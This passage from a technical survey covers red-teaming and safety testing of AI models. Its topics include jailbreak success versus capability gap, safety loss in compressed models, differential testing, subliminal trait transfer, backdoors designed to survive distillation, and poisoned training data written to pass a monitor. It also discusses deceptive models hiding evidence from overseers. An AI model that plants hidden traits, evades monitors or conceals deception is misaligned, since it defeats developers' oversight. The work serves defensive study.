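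Whichever search they choose, testers can fit it into the loop that Christiano described in 2016:

1. Developers train an agent and give the red team a copy.
2. The red team creates a situation in which it expects the agent to behave catastrophically, and runs the agent there.
3. The judge reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour was catastrophic.
4. If it was, the developers train the agent on that case, as if it had really happened.
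5. The red team attacks the new agent. The loop ends when a serious effort finds no more failures.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this loop on a small task. Its system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. One model suggested sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. The classifier failed when it accepted a sentence that did describe one.

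Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that they hoped it would miss. In the second, GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful passages. In the third, contractors used an editing tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would push it towards rating the text safe. The researchers added the new examples to the training data after each round.

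Before this training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, they took 26 minutes with it and 44 without. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random examples would take about 30,000 examples and cost $10,000. With the tool, each failure cost about $8.

On ordinary stories, the original classifier and the final one each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. A standard test therefore showed no difference between them, although one was twice as hard to attack.

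Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing", because the team had hoped for far greater reliability. The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance that the sentence described an injury at 0.1%.

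The researchers offered several explanations. They had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which led to many borderline injuries and few horrific ones. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. Some of the improvement may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The task also made benign failures easy, because a small model could miss an injury by misunderstanding the story. The researchers concluded that later experiments should use tasks in which a system needs skill to cause a catastrophe.

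### How strong the testers must be

Redwood's contractors understood injuries much better than the classifier did. People who test an advanced agent may not have that advantage.

Amplification is meant to keep the overseer stronger than the model it inspects. The overseer, Amp(M), is a person with M's help, so it should be more capable than M alone, and it can both search for failures and judge them. Hubinger calls its inspections of M *intermittent oversight*. They happen whenever the training target changes, so the overseer is always at least as strong as any target M has learned to imitate. But M may become stronger than those targets if it finds a much more compact way to do what they do, and it has to compress them well to be competitive. For example, a student that learns to replace a hundred consultations with one quick judgement may be able to handle problems its teacher had no time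 for. Even a stronger overseer could miss bad behaviour if hiding it is easier than detecting it.

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much relative strength matters. They ran four kinds of attack on more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair trying to persuade the other to produce harmful answers. They had first removed the attackers' own safety training, so that the attackers wouldn't refuse to take part. They estimated capability from scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and defined the gap between attacker and target as

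δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *a* and *t* are the shares of questions that the attacker and the target answered correctly. Across the targets they used for their forecast, the typical relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

For the most successful of the four methods, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request, the formula gives a success rate of about 31% when the two models are equally capable. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 82%, the rate falls to about 7%. If the scores are reversed, it rises to about 73%.

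The researchers expect human testers to become less effective as models overtake them. Their forecast represents a human attacker by a fixed exam score, although people learn new tricks and can use AI tools. The results are better evidence about AI attackers than about people.

Exam scores also miss much of what makes a model good at attacking or at resisting attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Specialised training can also make an attacker stronger than its size suggests. *Diverse and Efficient Red-Teaming* reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters attacked about as successfully as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, capability was only weakly related to resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models but was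 the easiest to fool. Resisting a hidden instruction may depend less on general knowledge than on keeping track of whose orders to follow.

A large capability gap is therefore a reason to distrust a red team that finds nothing, but a small gap doesn't show that the team is good. Developers can test the team more directly by planting known flaws in copies of the agent and seeing whether the testers find them.

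### Describing an input instead of producing it

A tester may suspect that an agent will fail in some situation but be unable to create that situation. For example, nobody can write out next year's tax law. *Relaxed adversarial training* lets the tester describe the situation instead. This description is called a pseudo-input.

Suppose the tester describes a class of inputs α, "questions about a tax law passed after training". The probability that a random request after release leads to unacceptable behaviour is at least

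P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

The first factor is the chance that a request fits the description, and the second is the chance that the agent behaves unacceptably if it does. If one request in 1,000 fits and the agent fails on one in 50 of those, this class alone causes a failure about once in 50,000 requests. The tester looks for the description with the largest product. Amp(M) estimates both factors, and training penalises M for the result while M keeps learning to imitate Amp(M).

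Intermittent oversight, by contrast, checks M between changes of target and leaves developers to repair whatever it finds. These checks have to be frequent, because a model that has already become deceptive may hide the evidence. In relaxed adversarial training, M learns partly from the overseer's assessment, so the assessment can discourage deception before it develops.

Christiano set two conditions for good pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of classes of inputs. A tester must be able to find one easily if the agent has a failure, and a good agent must be able to avoid failing on any of them. "An input that contains this phrase" is a fair description, but "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone" is unfair because it assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal. Weighting each description by its probability makes this rule less important, since a class of inputs that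 will almost never occur adds little to the penalty.

The difficult part for the overseer is estimating, from the agent's internals, how the agent would behave on inputs that nobody can show it. The overseer should start out uncertain and become confident only if it understands the agent well enough that it would have noticed a problem. Training must therefore produce an agent that is both capable and transparent enough to pass this inspection. *Relaxed adversarial training* calls this the hardest condition to meet and concludes that the method has little chance of working without a way to achieve that transparency.

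## Comparing a compressed model with its original

Developers often have good safety results for one model and then release a cheaper version of it. Repeating every test on the cheaper version takes time and money. However, several research groups have found that a cheaper version can still do well on ordinary benchmarks while being less safe than the original. This happens often enough that developers shouldn't rely on those benchmarks to show that the cheaper version is as safe.

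### Performance is a poor guide to safety

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers 17 compressed versions of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and reports each version's scores as a percentage of the original's. The safety score covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

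The rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. A value of 1 would mean that the versions ranked in the same order on both, and a value near 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. Seventeen versions of two models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but individual versions show that retained performance and retained safety can differ widely. One four-bit version of Llama kept 99.9% of the original's knowledge score but only 84% of its safety score. A heavily pruned version kept 40% of the reasoning score and all of the safety score, perhaps because it had trouble following instructions of any kind, including harmful ones.

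Distillation preserved reliability less predictably than quantization. The three distilled students kept 86%, 84% and 72% of their teachers' safety scores, and the student with the lowest safety score had the highest fairness score of all 17 versions. Each student began as a cut-down copy of its teacher, so some of the damage may come from removing parts of the teacher rather than from training the student to imitate it.

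Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and number format to count how many dangerous models a quality check would let through. In nine, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a small Llama model whose quality score rose by 8.5 points as its refusal rate fell by 68. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular four-bit methods, although these accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much bigger ones.

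The dangerous versions tended to lose the stock phrases that the originals used to begin refusals. A screen based on this change flagged all nine dangerous versions, plus one near miss, and cleared about half of the compressed versions. Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same models, so it may do worse on other models, but it could help testers decide which versions to examine first.

Pruning can do similar damage. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, asked models questions about people that couldn't be answered from the information given, so the right answer was always "unknown". When they removed half the weights of Mistral-7B, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Two other models pruned the same way showed almost no change in bias, so a developer can't assume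 that one model's result will hold for another.

For agents, a small loss of accuracy in following instructions may matter more than a biased answer. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, compressed Mistral-7B by replacing its weight matrices with simpler approximations, then gave models two written procedures and asked them to list the steps of one. The compressed model's perplexity rose by 7%, within the 15% that developers commonly accept, but each of its answers included an average of 1.7 steps that didn't belong to the procedure. A pruned version with a larger rise in perplexity included none. The models only listed the steps, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would carry out such a step.

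### Two four-bit copies of the same model

Rounding changes every weight slightly. Any disturbance of that size might weaken a model's refusals, or the effect might depend on the specific error in each weight. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) designed an experiment with three small chat models to distinguish between these explanations.

Four-bit rounding made one of the three models more likely to comply with attacks and another less likely. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at four bits. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant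 change.

Kaya then built models with the weights

W + *a*E

where W is the original weights, E is the rounding error and *a* sets its strength. Setting *a* to 1 gives the ordinary four-bit model, and −1 reverses every error. Other models received errors of the same size that Kaya had shuffled or replaced with random noise. On average, these random disturbances barely changed compliance (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). The real errors had a larger effect as *a* increased, and reversing them pushed the estimate the other way. Even at half strength, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its predictions of ordinary text had hardly changed.

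The shifts therefore came from the particular rounding errors. A different four-bit format, with its own pattern of errors, shifted neither model. These results show that a safety result for one four-bit copy may not apply to another copy of the same model, though three small models are too few to establish how common such shifts are.

### When students of a safer teacher become less safe

Training a student on the refusals of a safer teacher can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three existing chat models to reproduce the answers of a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, the teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. All three students had higher rates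 than the teacher before training, and their rates rose further after it.

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all the teacher's answers | Was the increase statistically significant? | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | No | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | Yes | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | Yes | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up when the researchers repeated the training, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6% over five runs.

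The teacher's answers are a likely explanation. About a third of them discussed a sensitive subject at some length while remaining safe. A student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning what is unsafe to say. In one case, o1-mini refused a Korean question about sending anthrax by post, while the Llama student replied with safety precautions for the sender. When the researchers kept only the teacher's short, plain refusals, two students became safer than they were at the start. Gemma still became less safe, so the long answers can't be the whole cause.

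### Answer flips

Average scores can hide this kind of damage because gains and losses cancel. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) defines a *flip* as an answer that changes from right to wrong, or the reverse, after compression. In its main comparison of quantization methods, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

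A compressed model can correct many mistakes because the original's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones. Models tend to have a smaller gap between the probabilities of their first and second choices on questions they get wrong, and when the gap is small, a slight disturbance can swap the two. In one four-bit version of Llama 2, 5% of the correct answers changed, compared with 13% of the incorrect ones.

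Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression changes 5% of the correct answers, so the model loses 30. Compression also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers, and half of those 60 become correct, so the model gains 30. Accuracy is still 60%, but 60 answers have switched between right and wrong. The 30 gains don't help a user who relied on one of the 30 lost answers.

Compression can also change the scores a model assigns to possible answers without changing the answer it gives. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues found in *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) that four-bit quantization changed only 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images, though the scores behind the answers could still shift. Testers who record probabilities as well as answers can see which answers are close to changing.

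### Running both models on the same inputs

*Differential testing* looks for these changes directly, by giving two systems the same inputs and examining the cases where they behave differently. For a compressed model, it works like this:

1. Testers freeze both models and give them the same instructions, tools and starting conditions.
2. They run both on a shared set of inputs, and run the original a second time to see how often it disagrees with itself.
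3. They search for further inputs on which the two models disagree.
4. A judge reads each pair of transcripts, in random order and without knowing which model produced which, and decides whether either contains a failure.
5. Testers repeat the serious cases to see how often they recur.

The second run of the original matters because many disagreements do not reflect lasting damage. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that moderate quantization changed whether a model endorsed a stereotype on 9–13% of prompts, about as many as random variation between answers would produce. Kaya found that even an eight-bit version, which predicted text almost as accurately as the original, changed the judge's verdict on 3–10% of prompts without shifting the overall rate. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study that reports only the flips beyond the number caused by restarting the software or changing how it groups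 requests.

Suppose testers run an original model and its compressed copy on the same 10,000 prompts. Each passes 99% of them, but they fail on different prompts.

| | Compressed copy passes | Compressed copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 9,800 | 100 |
| Original fails | 100 | 0 |

The original and the copy each fail 100 prompts, so their scores are identical, but they fail different prompts and therefore disagree on 200. If the copy had kept exactly the same weaknesses, both models would have failed the same 100 prompts. Suppose the judge finds that all the original's failures were needless refusals, while five of the copy's failures revealed a customer's password. The copy is clearly less safe, even though both models have the same average score and the same number of failures.

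McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Here the changes split 100 to 100, so the test detects no overall change. In Kaya's experiment with Llama, the judge's verdict changed on 67 of 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million, so it is good evidence of a real shift.

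Such a test is useful for questions about averages, but it can't make a severe failure acceptable. If two runs of the original already disagree on 180 prompts, compression may explain few of the 200 disagreements between the original and the copy. But the copy still leaked five passwords, and those leaks count as failures. Testers should rerun the prompts that caused them many times on both models, since the original might also leak passwords, only less often.

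### How DFLARE finds disagreements

A fixed set of prompts contains only the disagreements that happen to be in it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, built a program called DFLARE that looks for more. It searches for images that an original classifier and its compressed copy label differently, and needs only the probabilities that each model outputs. It starts from an image on which they agree, then repeats four steps:

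1. Change the image slightly, for example by blurring it or adding noise.
2. Show the result to both models, and stop if their top labels differ.
3. If the labels match, give the image a score.
4. Keep the new image if it scores at least as well as the best one so far, then choose the next kind of change, favouring kinds that have often raised the score.

The score is

H(x) = |*p*_f(x) − *p*_g(x)| / δ + O(x)

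where *p*_f and *p*_g are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to their shared top label, and δ is 0.001. O(x) is 1 if the two models' outputs are unlike any pair seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original is 90% sure that an image shows a cat and the copy is 88% sure. The first term is 20. If blurring the image lowers these figures to 85% and 70%, the first term rises to 150, so DFLARE keeps the blurred image and continues from there. The bonus for novelty is so small that it matters only when two images produce nearly the same gap.

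Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of models, including pruned, quantized and distilled copies. For each pair they started from 500 images, and DFLARE found a disagreement every time, after an average of about 25 tries. One of the copies had the same accuracy as its original, 91.2%, and disagreed with it on only 62 of 10,000 ordinary test images. Only about 19 in 10,000 images designed to fool a single model made an original and its copy disagree, so reusing attacks that worked on the original is a poor substitute for searching for differences between the two.

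A success rate of 100% also means that a disagreement isn't alarming in itself. Its seriousness depends on how natural the input is and how bad the new behaviour is. An image with enough noise may have no correct label. *DiffGAN*, a later program by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), partly addresses this by generating new, realistic images instead of altering existing ones. With the same testing budget, it found four times as many disagreements as an earlier method, and more of its images were valid. People may still have to check the images, which is slow.

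### What changes for an agent that takes many steps

DFLARE tests image classifiers, which output one label per image. An agent might read 20 files, send three messages and delete a folder in a single task, so almost every part of DFLARE needs to be replaced to test agents.

Blurring has no close equivalent for a written task. A language model could instead reword the request, move an instruction to another document or change what a tool returns. But a small change in wording can change what the agent should do. "Delete the drafts" and "delete the drafts folder" may require different actions, so testers must check that the agent's task is still clear.

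The comparison should also focus on what the agents do. Two agents can write different summaries and both do the job well, but a copy whose transcript nearly matches the original's can still run a command that deletes a folder. A search could score each situation by how much more likely the copy is than the original to take a dangerous action. If the original has a 2% chance of deleting the folder and the copy has a 10% chance, the search would keep that situation and look for variations that widen the gap.

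The hardest problem is that one different action puts the agents in different situations. If the copy opens the wrong file at step 3, its later actions will differ too, and testers can't easily tell which differences come from new mistakes. One solution is to replay a recorded history to both models and compare only the next action. With *p* and *q* as the two models' probabilities for each possible next token *v*, testers can measure the difference as

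TV = ½ Σᵥ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

The *total variation* between two models' predictions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured it on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The average total variation was typically close to the share of positions at which the most likely token changed. A value of 0.03 therefore suggests that the most likely token changed at about 3% of positions. It doesn't distinguish a change between two synonyms from a change between keeping a file and deleting it.

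The recorded histories usually come from the original, so replay has the same gap as training on a teacher's text, because the copy never has to continue from its own mistakes. *CompressionBench* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent compressed a model and improved its perplexity on fixed text, while the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 88% to 72%. Solving those problems required the model to build on its own earlier words. Testers therefore also need full runs, in which each agent starts from the same state and continues from the results of its own actions.

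Full runs are noisier than replay. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports that pairs of runs from identical prompts matched in their number of steps and tokens in 46 of 60 cases for one tool-using model, and in only 31 of 60 for another. Full runs also take many more model calls. If a search needs 25 tries, each try runs two agents for 40 steps, and testers repeat every run five times, finding one disagreement takes 10,000 calls. Testers can use replay to find suspicious steps with fewer calls, and save full runs for the tasks that contain them.

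If developers also quantize a distilled student, testers can compare the student with both its teacher and its quantized version. A failure that appears only in the quantized version probably comes from quantization.

### Flaws that both models share

Differential testing can't find a flaw that makes both models do the same wrong thing. Suppose the original and its copy each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 60 of those prompts are the same. The comparison reveals the 40 failures that are new in the copy and the 40 that disappeared. It won't show the 60 shared failures if both models behave the same way on them.

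This is a serious limitation, because compression aims to make the copy behave like the original. A more faithful copy preserves more of the original's flaws and produces fewer disagreements. If a student inherits its overseer's vulnerability to forged emails, the two will agree every time. The same is true if the student inherits behaviour that someone deliberately planted in its teacher.

Comparing the agent with an independently developed model can expose some of these flaws, since the two are less likely to share them. But models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes. Testers therefore also have to attack the compressed agent directly and judge its failures without using the original as the standard. If they find no disagreements, some may still remain on inputs they didn't try, unless someone can prove that the two models are equivalent.

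## Checking for hidden behaviour inherited from the teacher

Comparing a student with its teacher won't reveal a flaw they share. Developers can also miss the flaw if they read the student's training data beforehand and remove anything suspicious, because a student can pick up behaviour that no reader could find in that data.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a language model can pass on a liking for owls through lists of numbers. They called the effect *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other animals. It works like this:

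1. Researchers give one copy of a model a standing instruction to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher receives a few random numbers and continues the list. It does this thousands of times.
3. A filter discards every reply that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
4. The researchers train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
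5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before. Training on numbers might have caused that by itself, so the researchers also train a control student on lists from a copy that had no instruction. Any difference between the two students must come from the teacher's preference or from chance.

The effect varies widely. When the teacher was told to love Donald Trump, the student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students of teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

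Screening the lists would not have helped much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher with a preference from control lists. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the teacher's list about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

In the original experiments, transfer depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or from models that behaved very similarly. This is probably because a model uses the same weights for numbers and for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087". A student that starts with the teacher's original weights can learn the teacher's slight overuse of such numbers by changing in the same direction as the teacher did, which also makes it favour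 owls. A model with different weights links numbers and animals differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't make it favour owls.

A tester who looks only for the teacher's exact behaviour could miss what the student learned, because the student may not inherit the teacher's attitude. When Amjith and colleagues told teachers to hate cats, the students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model.

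Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the best reason to think the problem is limited. Most experiments on downloadable models use LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/*r*)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, *r* (the rank) is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, so developers who do that face less risk, at least from number lists. But Cloud and colleagues also found transfer in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

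In the same experiments, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the standing instruction used in its training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left that instruction blank. Someone who tested it with the instruction blank would have seen little wrong.

### Repeated distillation and larger datasets

Iterated amplification distils repeatedly, so it matters whether an inherited trait fades. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built three chains of ten students. Each chain began with a teacher trained to prefer owls. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers that its predecessor generated.

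The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students in the chains and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. These chains may be unusually favourable to the trait, because the researchers picked two of the three teachers for producing many lists that passed the filter.

The tenth students never mentioned owls without the standing instruction from training. But on every prompt, their activations differed from the original model's in the direction typical of an owl-loving teacher. Vo and colleagues then added a tenth student's average difference to the original model's activations, and that model began to mention owls, even without the standing instruction. The student therefore still had the trait, though a test of its answers alone would have missed it.

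In iterated amplification, a student may start from its predecessor instead of from a fresh copy. It then inherits any trait in the predecessor's weights directly, rather than through the training data, and keeps it unless something removes it. The student also shares its starting point with the copies of M that helped write its training data, and subliminal learning requires a shared starting point. Such a trait would probably fade more slowly than in these chains, though the experiment didn't test this. Pipelines that merge specialists can also meet this requirement if the specialists and the student all come from one earlier saved model.

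More data can make the problem worse. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured a trait τ after training on *n* examples as

Δ_τ(*n*) = *s*_τ(student of the teacher with the trait) − *s*_τ(control student)

where *s*_τ is the student's score for the trait. They then subtracted the largest rise among the alternatives, such as other animals, to see whether the student had learned the right trait. Suppose the teacher loves tigers, and the student's score for tigers is 25 points above the control's while its score for lions is 35 points above. The difference is −10, so the student has learned something about big cats but not yet the teacher's actual preference.

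The teacher's favourite came out ahead for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. Repeating a small set of examples more often didn't have the same effect. When the researchers kept the total at 60,000 rows, the trait grew stronger as more of the rows were distinct.

They also tried a teacher with an "evil" standing instruction. Its students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test prompts after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. Developers who test a student trained on a small pilot dataset may therefore see a weak or misdirected trait, then release a student with a much stronger one.

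### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a trigger and a response that someone deliberately planted in a model. It is harder to pass on to a student than a general preference, because the teacher behaves normally without the trigger, and the training data usually doesn't contain it.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six teachers with backdoors that other researchers had designed. The triggers made the teachers answer between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but none of the students answered more than 6%. The triggers almost never appeared in the training prompts, so the students got almost no information about them.

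De Muri and colleagues then designed backdoors specifically to survive distillation, which worked in up to about 60% of attempts on the students. Students of clean teachers gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, or 20% after training on mathematics. Some backdoors transferred even when the student was trained on a different dataset than the attacker had expected. The failure of older backdoors is therefore weak evidence that distillation will stop an attacker who plans for it.

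Whether a student inherits hidden behaviour also depends on the type of training. A student can learn from the text its teacher writes, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The probabilities contain much more information, since a teacher may give a slightly raised probability to an answer it never writes. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, using teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. Students that learned from text refused about 1% of triggered requests on average, the same as untrained models. Students that learned from probabilities on ordinary written prompts refused 57.5% on average, and up to 85.5%.

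Mansurov and colleagues describe the 2025 study as text-based distillation, but its students learned from probabilities too. Both studies therefore show that backdoors designed to survive distillation can pass to students through probabilities. The pipeline that DeepSeek describes also trains on probabilities, so its developers can't rely on the reassuring results for text.

Text can still carry other hidden properties. When teachers had studied the questions of a science exam, their students' scores on it rose, even if the students saw only the teachers' numbers. The result with numbers is weaker than it seems, because one student gained 3.5 points from a teacher that had studied the exam but also 2.0 points from a teacher that hadn't. Written answers gave much better evidence of transfer, with a gain of 5.1 points from the teacher that had studied the exam and none from the one that hadn't.

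In both studies, some students responded to their teacher's trigger. A student like that might also respond to other strings that its teacher would ignore. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this with a rare two-letter string that triggered a refusal. Unlike the other researchers, they put the trigger into the student's training data, in 150 of 3,000 prompts. They measured how specific each model's response was:

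S = (refusal rate with the trigger) − (average refusal rate with six other strings)

One group of teachers refused 96% of requests that contained the trigger and 51% of those with another string, a difference (S) of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so S was −0.03 and they had lost the backdoor. The trigger's position in the prompts made a large difference. When it was placed at random, all nine students became less specific than their teachers. When it always came at the end, the Qwen and Llama students became more specific, and the Gemma students changed little.

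Some students learned the backdoor without a backdoored teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts with human answers, plus the planted refusals. With the trigger at the end, Llama students trained this way reached an S of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for distilled ones. The Qwen students, the smallest, learned no specific response to the trigger without the teacher (0.01, compared with 0.51 with it). When the researchers left the trigger out of the training data, no student learned to respond to it specifically.

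The trigger's position also affected the students differently from their teachers. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end still refused 44–89% of requests when it was in the middle. Their students refused only 10–14% with the trigger in the middle, but 85–88% with it at the end. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle would have concluded that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

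| Study | What the student learned from | Had researchers put the trigger into the student's data? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Probabilities | No | Older backdoors rarely transferred; those designed for distillation reached about 60% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Text or probabilities, compared | No | About 1% through text, up to 85.5% through probabilities |
| Sumit and colleagues | Text and probabilities together | Yes, in 5% of prompts | Students often responded to a broader or narrower range of inputs than their teachers |

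LoRA can't explain the last of these results, because the researchers trained all the weights of their students.

### Screening the training data

Number lists are an extreme case, and ordinary text gives a monitor more evidence. But an attacker can search for text that the monitor accepts. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an AI model practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. With enough attempts, the model wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

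Even an accurate verdict on one batch of data may not hold once developers mix it with others. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of bad ones. A teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and everyone else's in English.

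Longer training doesn't explain this. The first student never used German, even when it trained on its 5,000 lists for as many steps as the second student. Training on twenty times as many of the teacher's lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose fits in a few lines. Let *a* be how strongly the student connects German with continuing lists of numbers, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. In the first dataset the two always occur together, so training fixes only their sum:

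*a* + *b* = 1

Training tends to put most of this into *a*. In an ordinary conversation there are no lists to continue, so only *b* matters, and the student answers in English. The clean data contain lists without Michael and without any trace of German, which adds a second equation:

*a* = 0

Now *b* has to be 1, and the name alone brings out the German.

The effect also occurred with data that contained openly bad behaviour. Some developers train on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to cheat, hoping that the model will behave well without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues found that a student trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction. When four fifths of the data were clean examples with a normal instruction, the rate under the cheating instruction was 15.7%. The rate under the normal instruction stayed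 at its original level, so the cheating instruction, which was meant to contain the bad behaviour, had become a trigger for it.

A pipeline with many teachers may create this kind of contrast by accident, for example if all of one teacher's examples include a particular standing instruction and the other teachers' examples don't. If testers train a separate trial student on each teacher's data, every trial student could pass even though the final student, trained on all the data, behaves badly. Testers therefore need to examine a student trained on the whole mixture.

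### Distillation as a way to remove behaviour

A model can also keep unwanted abilities after distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean by training it to copy a model that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. But when they then trained both models on Korean text, the first learned the language much faster than the second, because it still had an ability in Korean that its outputs had not shown.

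The researchers then trained a new model, with random starting weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The outputs contained no Korean, and unlike the first student, the new model had no old weights that could still encode the language.

Developers of a real system don't have a perfect model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted ability with existing methods and distilled the result into a new network. This too made relearning much slower, though it worked less well when the suppression was poor. Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

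θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to erase. The student starts from the old weights at α = 0 and keeps none of them at α = 1. The strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

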